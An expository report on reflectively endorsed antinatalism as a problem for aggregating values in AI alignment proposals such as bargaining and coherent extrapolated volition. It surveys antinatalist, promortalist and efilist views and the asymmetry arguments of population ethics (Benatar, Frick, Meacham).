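# Reflectively endorsed antinatalism and the aggregation of values

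## The question and where it was raised

Antinatalism is the view that bringing new people into existence is always, or nearly always, bad or wrong. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, define it more loosely as "the view that assigns a negative value to reproduction". Philosophers mostly discuss it as a question for would-be parents, but it also poses a problem for anyone who wants to combine many people's values into one decision.

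Suppose five people have to choose one future for everybody, and the choice will last. Four of them want a large, happy civilisation. They disagree about what it should look like but accept that some people in it will suffer. The fifth ranks a world with no people above every future the others want because, leaving animals aside, nobody would suffer in it. She has read the arguments on both sides, listened to the other four and thought about it for years. She isn't bluffing to get a better deal, and she bears the others no ill will.

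If the group decides by majority vote, the antinatalist loses four to one and gets something close to the outcome she thinks worst. If every member has a veto, the group can't agree on any civilisation. A small and gentle civilisation is a compromise only if she counts less suffering as an improvement, rather than accepting only zero suffering.

### The 2021 exchange

The problem came up in roughly this form in the comments on "Morality is Scary", a 2021 post by Wei Dai on an online forum for AI alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people want). Dai thought many alignment researchers had a flattering picture of human morality, in which people suspect they are confused about right and wrong and are eager to reason their way out. He believed this was true of only a small minority, notably moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. For most people, he preferred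 the account in Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which ties morality to the pursuit of status within a group.

If Dai was right, an AI that faithfully served people's values might still produce a terrible future. He wrote that a part of him feared many futures with "solved" alignment more than one in which a runaway AI wiped out biological life. When another commenter pressed him, he explained that he meant his selfish part and the part that leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that minimising suffering is the only or overriding aim. So Dai was already comparing an empty world with a populated one that contained suffering before anybody mentioned antinatalists.

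Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, tried to calm the fear by arguing that, with a reasonable way of combining values, the worst outcome to expect was a private utopia for every person, as isolated from the others as that person liked. She proposed combining values through bargaining among all living people, with everyone's death as the outcome if they failed to agree. She acknowledged that if every person on Earth took part, some might have values so strange that nothing worth agreeing on would be left, and the scheme might then have to filter out the outliers. One commenter thought it nearly certain that such people exist.

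Another suggestion was that crazy behaviour perhaps goes with lower intelligence. In a reply to that suggestion, a commenter stated the problem this report covers. The commenter first said that a bargain should represent the personal morality someone would endorse on reflection, not every base or conflicting drive in their head. Most people would happily lose some of their drives, so there is no point in bargaining on behalf of those. That rules out much of the craziness, but the commenter saw one remaining case and wrote that "reflectively endorsed antinatalism really is a problem". The commenter thought some people would endorse sacrificing everything to reach a world with no people and therefore no suffering. Since Kosoy's kind of bargaining aims at a guaranteed minimum for everyone it includes, a single participant with a strange enough view could prevent a sensible bargain.

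The commenter immediately added that Kosoy's latest version should avoid this. Elsewhere in the thread, a participant withdrew a closely related worry, that a handful of people could hold the whole bargain to ransom. The exchange therefore poses a clear problem but doesn't show that any particular scheme fails. The commenter also used "antinatalism" to cover more than the word means. Somebody can think it wrong to have children without wanting to sacrifice everything for an empty world. The person the commenter had in mind holds something closer to extinctionism, the view that it would be better if all people, or all beings able to suffer, ceased to exist.

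In the same reply, the commenter guessed at who holds such views. The commenter thought of intelligence as a multiplier that carries people further in whatever direction they are going, right or wrong. Moral outliers would then appear at both ends of the intelligence scale, with much more variety at the high end. The commenter expected few antinatalists of low intelligence, even counting people who hold the stance without ever putting it into words, and expected creative people to have odder moralities too. The commenter gave no data for any of this. The guess is plausible, since a person is unlikely to absorb antinatalism from the surrounding culture and most adherents probably had to think their way to it. But it is equally easy to imagine that the clever antinatalists are simply the ones who write their views down. If one participant is enough to wreck a scheme, it hardly matters how common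 antinatalists are or how intelligent they are.

### What the problem is made of

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will exist and who they will be. Ethical comparisons usually depend on whether a change makes somebody better or worse off. That test fails when the choice is whether a person will exist at all, since someone who never exists can't miss out on anything. It fails completely for an empty world, because nobody exists there for whom the world could be good or bad.

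The fifth member's preference is therefore a judgement about the world, not a report on how well she would do in her favourite future, because she wouldn't be there. What is good for a person and what that person judges good for the world usually overlap enough for people to ignore the difference, but the fifth member may enjoy her life, want it to continue and still judge that the world would be better with nobody in it.

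A scheme for combining values has to decide whether to count how well each person's own life goes or what each person wants for the world. If it counts only the first, it can easily satisfy an antinatalist who objects to suffering wherever it occurs, but it ignores what she cares about most. Kosoy's private utopias rely on the assumption that most people don't care much about what happens far away from them. That may be true of most people, but it isn't true of her, and a pleasant private universe doesn't address her objection to suffering in the others.

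Economists and decision theorists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The numbers also express how much the person would risk to get one outcome rather than another. "Utility" in this sense represents preference rather than happiness. The fifth member's function, for example, gives its highest number to a world in which she feels nothing.

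Value aggregation is any procedure that turns the differing values of many people into one ranking or choice, such as voting, adding up utilities or bargaining. Many such procedures include the modest requirement that the group not pass up a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own standards and none worse off. Kosoy wanted her solution to miss as few of these improvements as possible, and she gave an example of how they arise. Alice's private utopia contains something that revolts Bob but matters little to her, and vice versa. If they agree to remove both things, they both gain.

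Most moral disagreement leaves room for trades like that, but the five-person case may not. Any move from an empty world to a populated one makes the fifth member worse off by her own standards, and emptying an existing civilisation makes the other four worse off. Neither move is a Pareto improvement, so the principle can't rank the two worlds, and whichever one the group treats as the starting point has a large advantage before any discussion begins.

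### Coherent extrapolated volition

The commenter's stress on reflection goes back to an older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in California. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what a very powerful AI should do if its builders had solved the technical problem of making it do what they chose. He didn't want the programmers to write their own morality into the AI, or the AI to grant people's requests literally. He proposed that it should work out what people would want under better conditions.

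Yudkowsky explained the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. The full proposal goes well beyond errors of fact. It defines humanity's extrapolated volition as what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The clause about the people we wish we were addresses a harder example, in which Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts others and has to be stopped, but in fact Fred hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and if he felt less of it he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky argued that the murder is therefore no part of Fred's volition.

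An antinatalist who wants the world empty during a bout of depression, or because she badly overestimates how miserable other people are, might well drop the wish under extrapolation, just as Fred drops box A. But if she would keep it with all the facts and arguments in front of her, and with the character she wants to have, the procedure can't set her view aside as a mistake, because it has no other way of finding mistakes. This is why reflective endorsement, which means holding a value after informed, careful and consistent thought about it and about one's other values, is so important in the 2021 comment.

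Extrapolation can also turn people who currently like the idea of a crowded future into antinatalists. A related worry appears in a reader's comment on *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. The reader recalled the philosopher David Sobel's objection to ideal advisers, that a perfected version of a person might find the original's life so poor by comparison that it recommended death. The reader suggested giving the idealised self only the knowledge and skills that the real person could acquire with enough time. That might prevent contempt for one's unimproved life, but it doesn't address people who reach antinatalism by argument.

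Once the AI has the extrapolated wishes, it has to combine them, and Yudkowsky explicitly rejected a simple majority vote. A strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60%, and a more settled philosophy adds weight. Taken alone, this favours a small group of convinced antinatalists. But he also held that it should take little agreement to rule out a narrow slice of possible futures and a lot to direct humanity into one.

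On the most natural reading, the antinatalist does badly under both rules. An empty world is a very narrow target, so reaching it would need enormous agreement, while everyone else could easily say "no" to it. But Yudkowsky gave no way to measure how narrow a slice of the future is. "Let there be no more births" also sounds like a "no", and whether it rules out one kind of event or nearly all of the future depends on how it is described. He demoted these rules in the same essay anyway, because he had come to fear that a built-in habit of compromise would be nearly impossible to remove later.

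He also allowed that the procedure might find nothing that humanity coherently wants, in which case the AI should fail safely and not force an answer. Arbital's restatement treats this as less of a problem. Where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, the AI should leave the matter alone. People might never agree on pizza toppings, but nearly all of them would want not to be turned into paperclips. The fifth member might rank a universe of paperclips level with her favourite, since it has no people and no suffering in it, but "nearly all" lets the scheme go ahead without her. Coherent extrapolated volition guarantees no individual a minimum, and Yudkowsky granted in 2004 that a coherent 80% might use it to disenfranchise the other 20%. Kosoy wanted a guarantee for every person, which protects minorities much better but for the same reason gives a lone dissenter far more power.

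In both proposals, only people alive at the time take part. Arbital defends this as a simple boundary that everyone in the present political process can accept, and argues that if we ought to care about others, our extrapolated wishes will take care of them. In a dispute about creating people, this means that those who might be created have no say. The four can speak on behalf of possible people who would be happy, and the fifth on behalf of those who would be miserable.

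### Three questions

Three questions about the fifth member are easy to confuse. The first is whether she is right. The second is how many people, if any, would agree with her after careful reflection. The third is what a collective procedure should do if some of them would.

An answer to one doesn't settle the others. A moral view can be false and still survive reflection in some people, if careful thinkers start from different intuitions and reflection doesn't bring them to agree. It could also be true and have no adherents, because minds shaped by evolution might be unable to take it seriously. Kosoy doubted that many negative utilitarians would truly hold to their view under pressure, which is a claim about people rather than about whether the view is correct. Althaus, by contrast, holds in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that some people's values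 may be incompatible with an excellent future, even in idealised form. The cases there are malevolence and ideological fanaticism, so they only indirectly support the worry about antinatalists, who are usually motivated by compassion.

Being sure that the fifth member is wrong doesn't settle the question about procedure. The other four could exclude her for being wrong, but she is just as sure that they are wrong, and a rule that lets whoever is right exclude whoever is wrong needs somebody to decide who is right. Yudkowsky declined to be that person, and wouldn't even write a bill of rights into the starting design, because he expected at least three of any ten rights he wrote down to be wrong.

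## What antinatalists do and do not ask for

The fifth member of the group puts a world with no people at the top of her list. Many antinatalists wouldn't go that far, and a few would go further. In the mildest form of antinatalism, a person decides not to have children herself but thinks others can do as they like. A stricter antinatalist holds that nobody should have children. Promortalists claim that it is at least usually better for existing people to die than to live on. Some people want all sentient life to end, including every animal that can suffer.

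These demands would affect the other four members very differently. Someone who merely stays childless asks nothing of them. Someone who opposes every birth asks them to give up future descendants and the civilisation they hoped for, but not their own lives. A promortalist thinks their deaths would usually be an improvement. Antinatalists disagree about whether anyone who accepts the milder demands can consistently reject the stronger ones.

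### Extinction, and of which species

If nobody has children, humanity dies out. Häyry (2024), in *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher*, sorts antinatalists mainly by how they respond to this. Some reject extinction. Others accept it, either for humans alone or for other species as well, depending largely on what they value. If only suffering counts, a mouse's suffering counts too, and all sentient life should end. People who value every living thing may want humans to die out so that other species can recover. The philosopher Julio Cabrera argues from human dignity instead. He thinks parents treat a child as a mere means by bringing it into a life they control. His argument covers only humans, and on Häyry's reading it makes extinction a regrettable result that is nobody's fault.

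Antinatalists who reject extinction have a few ways to avoid it. Conditional antinatalists want fewer births, or births only where the child can expect a good life. Häyry thinks "selective pronatalism" would be a better name, since they encourage the births they approve of. Others would end births altogether but keep existing people alive, through medicine that stops ageing or by copying minds into computers. Häyry has no decisive objection to the medicine, provided people may choose to die. He rejects the copying because he thinks it would create a new individual and so be another kind of birth.

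Häyry and Sukenick use a finer scale, which runs from people who oppose the reproduction of anything, including self-copying machines and extraterrestrials, to people who object only when the parents are poor. Häyry would end human births and the breeding of farm animals but leave wild animals alone, whereas Sukenick would have wild animals die out too.

Lawrence Anton, an antinatalist activist and video blogger, thinks someone can oppose every human birth and still reject extinction as a goal. Häyry and Sukenick, who quote him, test his position with the doctrine of double effect, a rule from Catholic moral philosophy. It permits an act with a bad side effect if the act is not itself wrong, the person neither intends the bad effect nor uses it to get the good one, and the good is large enough. For example, a rescuer may drag someone out of a burning house even if this breaks the person's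 arm, as long as the rescuer does not intend the injury.

An antinatalist who objects to childbearing because it harms women could gladly accept humanity's survival, since artificial wombs would solve her problem. Häyry and Sukenick think avoiding extinction makes little sense for an antinatalist who objects because future lives would be bad. That conclusion seems hasty, because births could end without extinction if the people already alive didn't die. Anton has said he would have no issue with that outcome.

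### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

David Benatar, whose book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) made him the best-known antinatalist philosopher, gives two main reasons for his view. He sees an asymmetry between the good and bad things in a life, and he thinks lives go much worse than people believe, so that even the best are very bad. An obvious retort is to ask why anyone should go on living if life is so bad.

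Benatar answers that a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting, because the two judgments call for different standards. Before a person exists, nobody has an interest in coming into existence, so he thinks even a small harm is enough reason not to start a life. Someone who already exists usually has an interest in continuing to live, and their life stops being worth continuing only if its harms are bad enough to defeat that interest.

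His view of abortion depends on when this interest begins. He thinks a fetus probably becomes sentient at around 28 to 30 weeks. Before then, he considers abortion morally required, though he doesn't want the law to require it. Afterwards, the fetus has at least a rudimentary interest in living, and the case for ending its life has to outweigh that interest.

He also regards death as a harm in itself. It deprives people of good things they would have had, and it annihilates them, which he thinks is bad even when death is the lesser evil. He counts death among the reasons not to have children, since everyone who comes into existence will have to die. Häyry calls this view that both life and death are bad "bipolar pessimism". It is unusual among pessimists. Schopenhauer, for example, thought life was full of suffering but saw death as a release from it.

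### From antinatalism to promortalism

Several philosophers think Benatar's defence fails. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, grants him both of the harms of death and argues that promortalism follows anyway. The argument comes down to three premises:

1. Death deprives a person overall only if the rest of that person's life would have been good overall.
2. For nearly everyone, the rest of life would be bad overall.
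3. The harm of annihilation is too small to change the result.

If all three are true, death is good on balance for most people.

The first premise is a standard way to measure what a person loses by dying. If the rest of their life would be worth 100 units, they lose 100, and if it would be worth minus 100, death spares them that much. Leak imagines somebody who gets one nice meal a week and spends the rest of the time walking on hot coals. Death would deprive this person of the meals, but nobody would call it a deprivation overall.

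The second premise is meant to come from Benatar, who says that for every charmed life there are millions of wretched ones. He allows that optimism can improve a life. Suppose someone's remaining years are worth minus 20 but a cheerful outlook adds 30. The total is then plus 10, so death would be bad for that person. But Benatar thinks optimism can make a life's total positive only if it would otherwise be just below zero, and Leak replies that Benatar's descriptions of life imply almost everybody is far below zero. The exceptions would be cheerful people in their prime who escape most of the illness and frustration that Benatar considers normal.

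Benatar has the most room to resist this premise. "Very bad" could mean too bad to be worth starting, or it could mean that the remaining years are worth less than nothing, and he uses two standards to keep those judgements separate. Leak's calculation puts everything on one scale, with death at zero. If the interest in continuing to live has its own weight, rather than counting as one more good in the sum, a life with more bad than good may still be worth continuing. But then Benatar has to explain how strong this interest is and why people whose lives are so bad usually have it. Häyry raises the same difficulty, that it is hard to see how death can usually be a harm if even the best lives are very bad.

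Benatar compares annihilating a person to destroying a revered painting that is damaged beyond repair. Destroying the painting may be better, but it is still regrettable. Leak points out that destroying it is still the better choice, despite the regret. He adds that an antinatalist might more fittingly compare people to statues of Stalin, which it would have been better never to put up.

A stronger case for the badness of annihilation comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Her "Limbo Man" can live his life straight through or interrupt it with a long coma and live the rest afterwards. The coma adds nothing to his experience, and everyone he cares about pauses too, so he misses nothing. If he still prefers the coma, he must simply want to put off the end. Leak answers with a variation, also from Kamm, in which the uninterrupted life contains slightly more good things. The sensible choice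 is then to take the extra goods and die sooner, so delay can't matter very much.

Limbo Man dies in the end whatever he chooses, so the variation strictly shows only that *delaying* annihilation matters little. But ordinary people can also only delay annihilation, so the variation still weakens Benatar's defence. His defence would be much better for people who could live indefinitely.

Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, derives promortalism differently, from Benatar's asymmetry. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for the dead, because they no longer exist. If he was right, death brings an absence of pain, which is good, and an absence of pleasure, which isn't bad, so it is better to stop existing.

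Benatar has replied that promortalism follows from his view only when combined with Epicurus's view of death, that few people believe Epicurus, and that Epicureans must also accept that killing someone isn't bad for the victim. Sullivan-Bissett accepts the first point, but notes that few people believe Benatar either, which he doesn't count against his own position. On killing, she cites an argument that a murderer can wrong a victim without harming them, by violating their right to decide about their own life. Benatar has also objected that if death can't be bad for the dead, it can't be good for them. She answers that he already calls it better never to have existed, even though there is nobody for whom it is better.

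So Benatar faces an argument for promortalism whether or not death deprives people of anything. But both arguments concern only what is better. Sullivan-Bissett distinguishes this from any claim that morality or reason requires a person to die, and Leak likewise gives no advice about how to act.

The arguments also don't apply to every antinatalist. Häyry recommends what he calls pragmatic antinatalism, which drops the claim that all lives are bad. It holds that some lives are good and some are terrible, that nobody can guarantee which kind a child will get, and that nobody misses out by not being born. On this view it is wrong to take the risk on a child's behalf, but someone whose life is going well has no reason to want it to end. The arguments similarly don't apply to people who oppose procreation because a child can't consent to it, since existing people can speak for themselves.

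### Killing and efilism

Benatar distinguishes "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children and the species dies out, from "killing-extinction", and accepts only the first. Häyry tested how firmly he holds this view with a story about the last human, who is dying, and the last guinea pig, Marzipan, who is healthy but whose life will become miserable once nobody is left to look after her. Häyry expected Benatar to say that the human should painlessly kill Marzipan before dying. Benatar said that this would be right if Marzipan were already suffering unspeakably, but that the normal life she still had ahead of her made the case harder. He also denied that the dilemma had anything distinctively to do with antinatalism.

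Most other advocates of extinction also oppose killing. *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* supports only voluntary extinction for humankind. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants humans to leave the planet to other species, has the motto "May we live long and die out". One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group that has called for killing everyone, but out of concern for the biosphere rather than human suffering.

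The harder case is efilism, named for "life" spelled backwards. It grew out of the videos of a YouTuber known as Inmendham, and Häyry and Sukenick date it to 2011. They define it as the view that all life has negative value and should end, but say that efilists mostly talk about suffering. Ending all life is easy to confuse with ending suffering, because even though plants and bacteria don't suffer, if they survived, creatures that do might evolve from them again.

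Many efilists see no special barrier to taking life. They often endorse a "Big Red Button" that would end all life at once. Negative utilitarianism, on its simplest reading, would make pressing it a duty, and critics have long objected to the theory for this reason. The imaginary button works perfectly, but Häyry argues that any real attempt would fail and would probably add to the suffering in the world, so efilists have reason to oppose one by their own standard. Inmendham is relaxed about how individuals behave. He has said he doesn't mind if an antinatalist has a child tomorrow, so long as they understand the principle and wish they could live up to it.

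Other antinatalists are unenthusiastic about efilism, mainly because of what it would do to wild animals. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, calls it human hubris. Benatar uses the same word about plans to intervene in nature, and says the human track record gives no reason to think people are great mitigators of suffering. His objection is partly about the planners' competence, and that part would not apply to a being that could end animal suffering reliably and painlessly.

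### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about whether being extinct would be a further harm. Some, including Torres, think it would not be, so there would be nothing to regret if everyone freely chose not to have children. Others count everything that future people would have enjoyed or achieved as a further loss. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.

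An extinctionist welcomes extinction itself but can still dread the process. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who holds a suffering-focused view, calls an empty world the best possible one but won't call it good. Benatar worries about the last generation, who would grow old with nobody to look after them and whose misery might justify creating a few more people to ease the decline.

### Three choices

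Three imaginary choices help distinguish these views. In the first, everyone painlessly becomes infertile. In the second, everyone painlessly ceases to exist. In the third, existing people live on indefinitely and nobody new comes into existence. Anton and Häyry have commented on cases much like some of these. The other entries in the table are inferences from what each view values.

| View | Everyone becomes infertile | Everyone ceases to exist | Existing people live on, with no births |
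|---|---|---|---|
| Against births only (Anton) | Welcomes the end of births, but may object to force | No reason to want it | Accepts, if people can opt out |
| Benatar | Welcomes the end of births, but fears for the last generation | Rejects, because death is a harm | Can accept, while lives remain worth continuing |
| Voluntary extinctionism (Häyry) | Would not impose it | Might choose it in a thought experiment, but not in reality | Accepts, with a right to die |
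| Promortalism | Leaves existing people alive | Accepts | Rejects, unless lives improve greatly |
| Efilism | Not enough | Not enough while animals remain | Rejects |

The third choice matters most to people who live alongside antinatalists, because someone who objects only to births can accept it and so need not threaten anybody now alive. Anton imagined a serum that stopped people dying of old age. He didn't object to it as long as nobody was forced to take it and those who took it had no children. He added that it probably conflicts with a pro-extinction view, because it prolongs the species. Häyry and Sukenick object that accidents and violence would eventually kill everyone anyway. That is a doubt about whether the serum would work, and it doesn't affect what an antinatalist could accept if it did. The fifth member of the group would still turn it down, because people could then suffer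 indefinitely.

The second choice makes extinction painless, but it still cuts short every existing person's life, and on Benatar's view that harms almost all of them. An extinctionist who chooses it must either think this harm is worth accepting or agree with Epicurus that death isn't a harm.

Häyry says he would probably press a red button that made humanity vanish, but not a blue one that made everybody infertile. One reason is that infertility would prolong humanity's end and leave time for pointless suffering. Another is that mass infertility could really happen, so he treats the blue button as a practical question and the red one as a fantasy. He admits that his justification for pressing the red button, that nobody would be left to complain, is a poor one. In real life he wouldn't impose extinction on people who want to live or encourage anyone to try. A procedure for combining values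 that used only his ranking of outcomes would record his preference for the red button but leave out his refusal to force extinction on anyone.

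## Asymmetries between creating happy and miserable people

A couple learn that any child they conceive would spend a short life in agony. Almost everyone would say the child's suffering gives them a strong reason not to conceive. Another couple learn that their child would be very happy, but they don't want children. Hardly anyone would say they owe it to the child to conceive.

Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. Put as claims about reasons, it amounts to this:

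- If a person's life would be miserable, that is a reason not to create the person.
- If a person's life would be happy, that is no reason, for the person's own sake, to create them.

*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Earl 2017) defines a happy person as one whose life is worth living and a miserable person as one whose life isn't, so a happy life may still contain a lot of pain. Earl credits the philosopher Jan Narveson with first stating the two claims together, in 1967. Jeff McMahan called them "the Asymmetry" in a 1981 article, and the name is still used.

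The words "for the person's own sake" matter because people also have children for other reasons. Some religious people believe God wants them to have children, and some nationalists believe their country needs more babies. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), a reply to a group of critics, Benatar points out that neither belief conflicts with the asymmetry, since the religious parents have children for God's sake and the nationalists for the nation's.

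### How the asymmetry can lead to antinatalism

Each claim seems harmless alone. The trouble starts because parents can't know which kind of life a child will have.

Suppose 99 in 100 new lives are happy and one is miserable, and a happy life is worth 50 units to the person who lives it and a miserable one minus 50. If both kinds count, the expected value of a birth (the average weighted by probability) is 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 50 = 49. But if happy lives give no reason to create anyone, it seems they should enter the sum as zero, which makes the expected value 0.99 × 0 − 0.01 × 50 = −0.5. Making the happy lives happier doesn't change this value. Cutting the miserable lives to one in a million brings it closer to zero but leaves it negative.

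This differs from giving suffering lexical priority over happiness, because happiness can still make up for suffering in the life of someone who already exists. Happiness stops counting only when the question is whether to create someone.

We also can't conclude from a negative number that nobody should have children, because other people's interests count too. A parent's pleasure in raising a child, for example, could easily be worth more than half a unit. This argument is weaker when a group is choosing a whole future. If that future included a trillion births, ten billion people would be miserable, and nearly everyone whose interests might outweigh their misery would also be created as part of the same choice.

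The calculation questionably assumes that if happiness gives no reason to create people, it has no weight at all. Happiness might cancel a reason against creating people without adding a reason in favour. Pearson, in *Child-focused Arguments Against Procreation*, a master's thesis, calls this kind of consideration a disabler, and gives the example of a prankster who puts a mild poison and its antidote in somebody's drink. The antidote cancels the harm of the poison, but nobody would recommend the drink because of it. If the 99 happy lives cancel the miserable one in this way, a birth is neutral overall. This may be the most natural way for a believer in the asymmetry to avoid antinatalism, but it implies that one person's happiness can make up for another person's misery, yet has no weight when there is no misery to make up for.

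The asymmetry can also lead to antinatalism without any appeal to miserable lives. A perfect life is better than a good but imperfect one. By the asymmetry, creating the perfect life is no better than creating nobody. If any two outcomes can be ranked, creating nobody is then at least as good as creating the perfect life, and therefore better than creating the imperfect one. Since every real life is imperfect, the argument implies that creating nobody is better than creating any real person, even one with a good life.

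To block this, a defender can deny that all outcomes can be ranked, or can let the ranking of two options depend on what else is available. The second move gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that someone who prefers tea to coffee, say, shouldn't switch to coffee on hearing that the café also has juice. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, argues that the procreation asymmetry is incompatible with a plausible version of this principle.

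### Frick's conditional reasons

In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry*, Johann Frick (2020) rejects adding up well-being to decide whether to create people. He thinks philosophers have struggled to defend the asymmetry because they treat well-being as something to promote, so that there is always a reason to create more of it. On his account, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. If someone exists or will exist, we have reason to make their life go well, but we have no reason to create a person in order to have somebody to benefit.

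In his dissertation, *Making people happy, not making happy people*, Frick (2014) compares creating people to making promises. You have a reason not to make a promise you would break, but no reason to make one just because you would keep it. Likewise, on his view, we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no reason to create someone just because they would be happy. In both cases, a standard applies to anyone who performs the act, and not performing it also meets the standard.

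*Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell 2025) traces Frick's account to a "wide-scope" principle and two rules for drawing inferences from it. Bykvist and Campbell consider the account more plausible than earlier ones but criticise it. Roughly, a wide-scope reason applies to a whole "if" sentence, in this case "make sure that, if you create someone, that person is happy". A couple can comply by having a happy child or no child, and can fail only by having a miserable one. Both halves of the asymmetry therefore follow from a single principle.

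The earlier difficulty returns once there is risk. A couple who have a child have a 99% chance of meeting the standard, but they are certain to meet it if they have none. If only this standard mattered, they should stay childless. People make promises even though they might break them, but promises are useful for other reasons, and the same may be true of children. Anyone who accepts Frick's account and wants humanity to continue therefore needs a reason other than the happiness of future people.

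Aaron (2022) argues that the analogy with promising breaks down, and that the asymmetry doesn't follow from the idea that we help people for their own sakes. A kept promise has little value apart from the person we owe it to, so it makes sense that extra promises add nothing, but many people think a happy life is worth having in a way that a kept promise isn't. Chappell's *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to bring valuable things into existence with reasons that concern a person. Somebody can care about a possible child's happiness for the child's sake and still think it counts in favour of having the child. Frick needs to show that this is a mistake, but the comparison with promises only illustrates his view for people who already share it.

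### Meacham's harm-minimising view

Any account of the asymmetry must also address the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, the child gets a bad start, though its life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, who would have been better off. Most people think she should have waited, but the child she had can't complain that waiting would have been better for it, since it would never have existed.

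In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012), Meacham tries to solve this problem while keeping the asymmetry. He defines the harm to a person who exists in an outcome as the gap between their well-being in it and the highest well-being they would have in any available outcome, counting it as zero wherever they don't exist. People who don't exist in an outcome can't be harmed in it. His rule is to choose an option that minimises total harm.

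When the same people exist either way, this view compares losses in the ordinary way. If one option gives two people 10 units each and the other gives them 15 and 0, the first leaves one person 5 units short of their best outcome and the second leaves the other person 10 short, so the first is right. Creating a happy person does no harm, because they are at their peak in the only outcome where they exist, and not creating them does no harm either. Creating a miserable person does harm, because they would have had zero by not existing.

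In Meacham's example, the choice is between creating nobody and creating two people, one at +5 and one at −5. Creating nobody does no harm and creating the pair does 5 units, so the rule requires creating nobody. It would still require this if the happy person were at +5,000. With the 100 lives from the earlier calculation, creating them does 50 units of harm and creating nobody does none, so as far as that calculation goes, Meacham has only restated the problem.

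He addresses the non-identity problem by treating the two possible children as the same person for moral purposes. He calls them counterparts, a term from David Lewis's theory of what might have been. If the child born now has a well-being of 5 and the later one would have 10, having a child now does 5 units of harm. The matching is "saturating" because it pairs as many people as possible across the two outcomes. People who are exactly alike in both outcomes before the choice must be paired with each other, and the rest are paired in a way that makes the harm smallest. Koehler, in a *Critical summary* of the paper written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, finds this last condition rather ad hoc.

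Meacham argues that his view doesn't favour extinction in realistic cases. Having a child has effects that spread outwards and will harm some people, but so does not having one, and he sees no reason to expect more harm from having the child. That may reassure prospective parents, but it doesn't help when somebody can choose for everyone at once. Koehler shows this with an imaginary world council that could destroy the planet with bombs. Bombing would harm six billion people by 20 units each and another billion by 9 units each, or 129 billion units in total. Not bombing would lead to ten trillion happy lives and a trillion slightly below zero, and would do a trillion units of harm. Under Meacham's rule, the council should bomb, however happy the ten trillion would be. One reader replied that people who find the theory's rationale compelling should accept this.

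Extinction can win even when nobody would be miserable. Michelle Hutchinson, who reviewed Koehler's summary, raised this worry about equal and unequal futures, and Meacham discussed a version with these options:

| Option | Well-being of each person | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal future | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Equal future | 2, 2 and 2 | 1 |
| Nobody exists | none | 0 |

In the unequal future, the person at 1 could have had 2, and in the equal future, somebody at 2 could have had 3. Only the empty option does no harm, so the rule requires it, although everybody in both futures would be glad to be alive. This doesn't depend on how counterparts are assigned, since the result is the same if the same three people exist in both futures. If either populated future were the only alternative to emptiness, the rule would permit it. Meacham therefore blocks the argument from imperfect lives in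 pairwise choices by letting other options affect the answer, but the antinatalist result returns when there are several good futures to choose from, as there would be in any real choice about the long-term future.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar argues for a stronger conclusion by a different route. The procreation asymmetry concerns what people have reason to do, and it leaves open whether a happy person benefited from being born. Benatar starts with what is good and bad:

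1. When somebody feels pain, that is bad.
2. When somebody feels pleasure, that is good.
3. When there is no pain, that is good, whether or not anybody is around to benefit.
4. When there is no pleasure, that is not bad, unless somebody is missing out on it.

The claims cover all kinds of harms and benefits, not only pain and pleasure. A case from Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, illustrates the argument. Jane Doe would either have an exceptionally good life with some pain in it or never exist.

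| | Jane exists | Jane never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing with respect to pain, but that existing is not better with respect to pleasure. The pleasure would be good for Jane if she existed, but if she never exists, she isn't missing it. He calls its absence "not bad", meaning that it is no worse than the pleasure would have been. Never existing therefore has one advantage and existing has none, so he concludes that never existing is better and that coming into existence harms her.

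Benatar's conclusion doesn't depend on how much pleasure and pain there is. Thaddeus Metz objected that we would need to know the amounts to reach a verdict. Benatar replied that, once we accept his evaluations, nothing counts in favor of existence, so there is no amount to measure. Brill (2012), in *Sick and Healthy*, notes that a life whose only bad moment was a single pinprick would seem to be a net harm. A life with nothing bad in it would be "neither a harm nor a benefit", as Brown quotes Benatar. Draper adds that if the world held only Adam and Eve, both blissfully happy, Benatar would have to say that adding even happier people makes things worse if the newcomers feel any pain.

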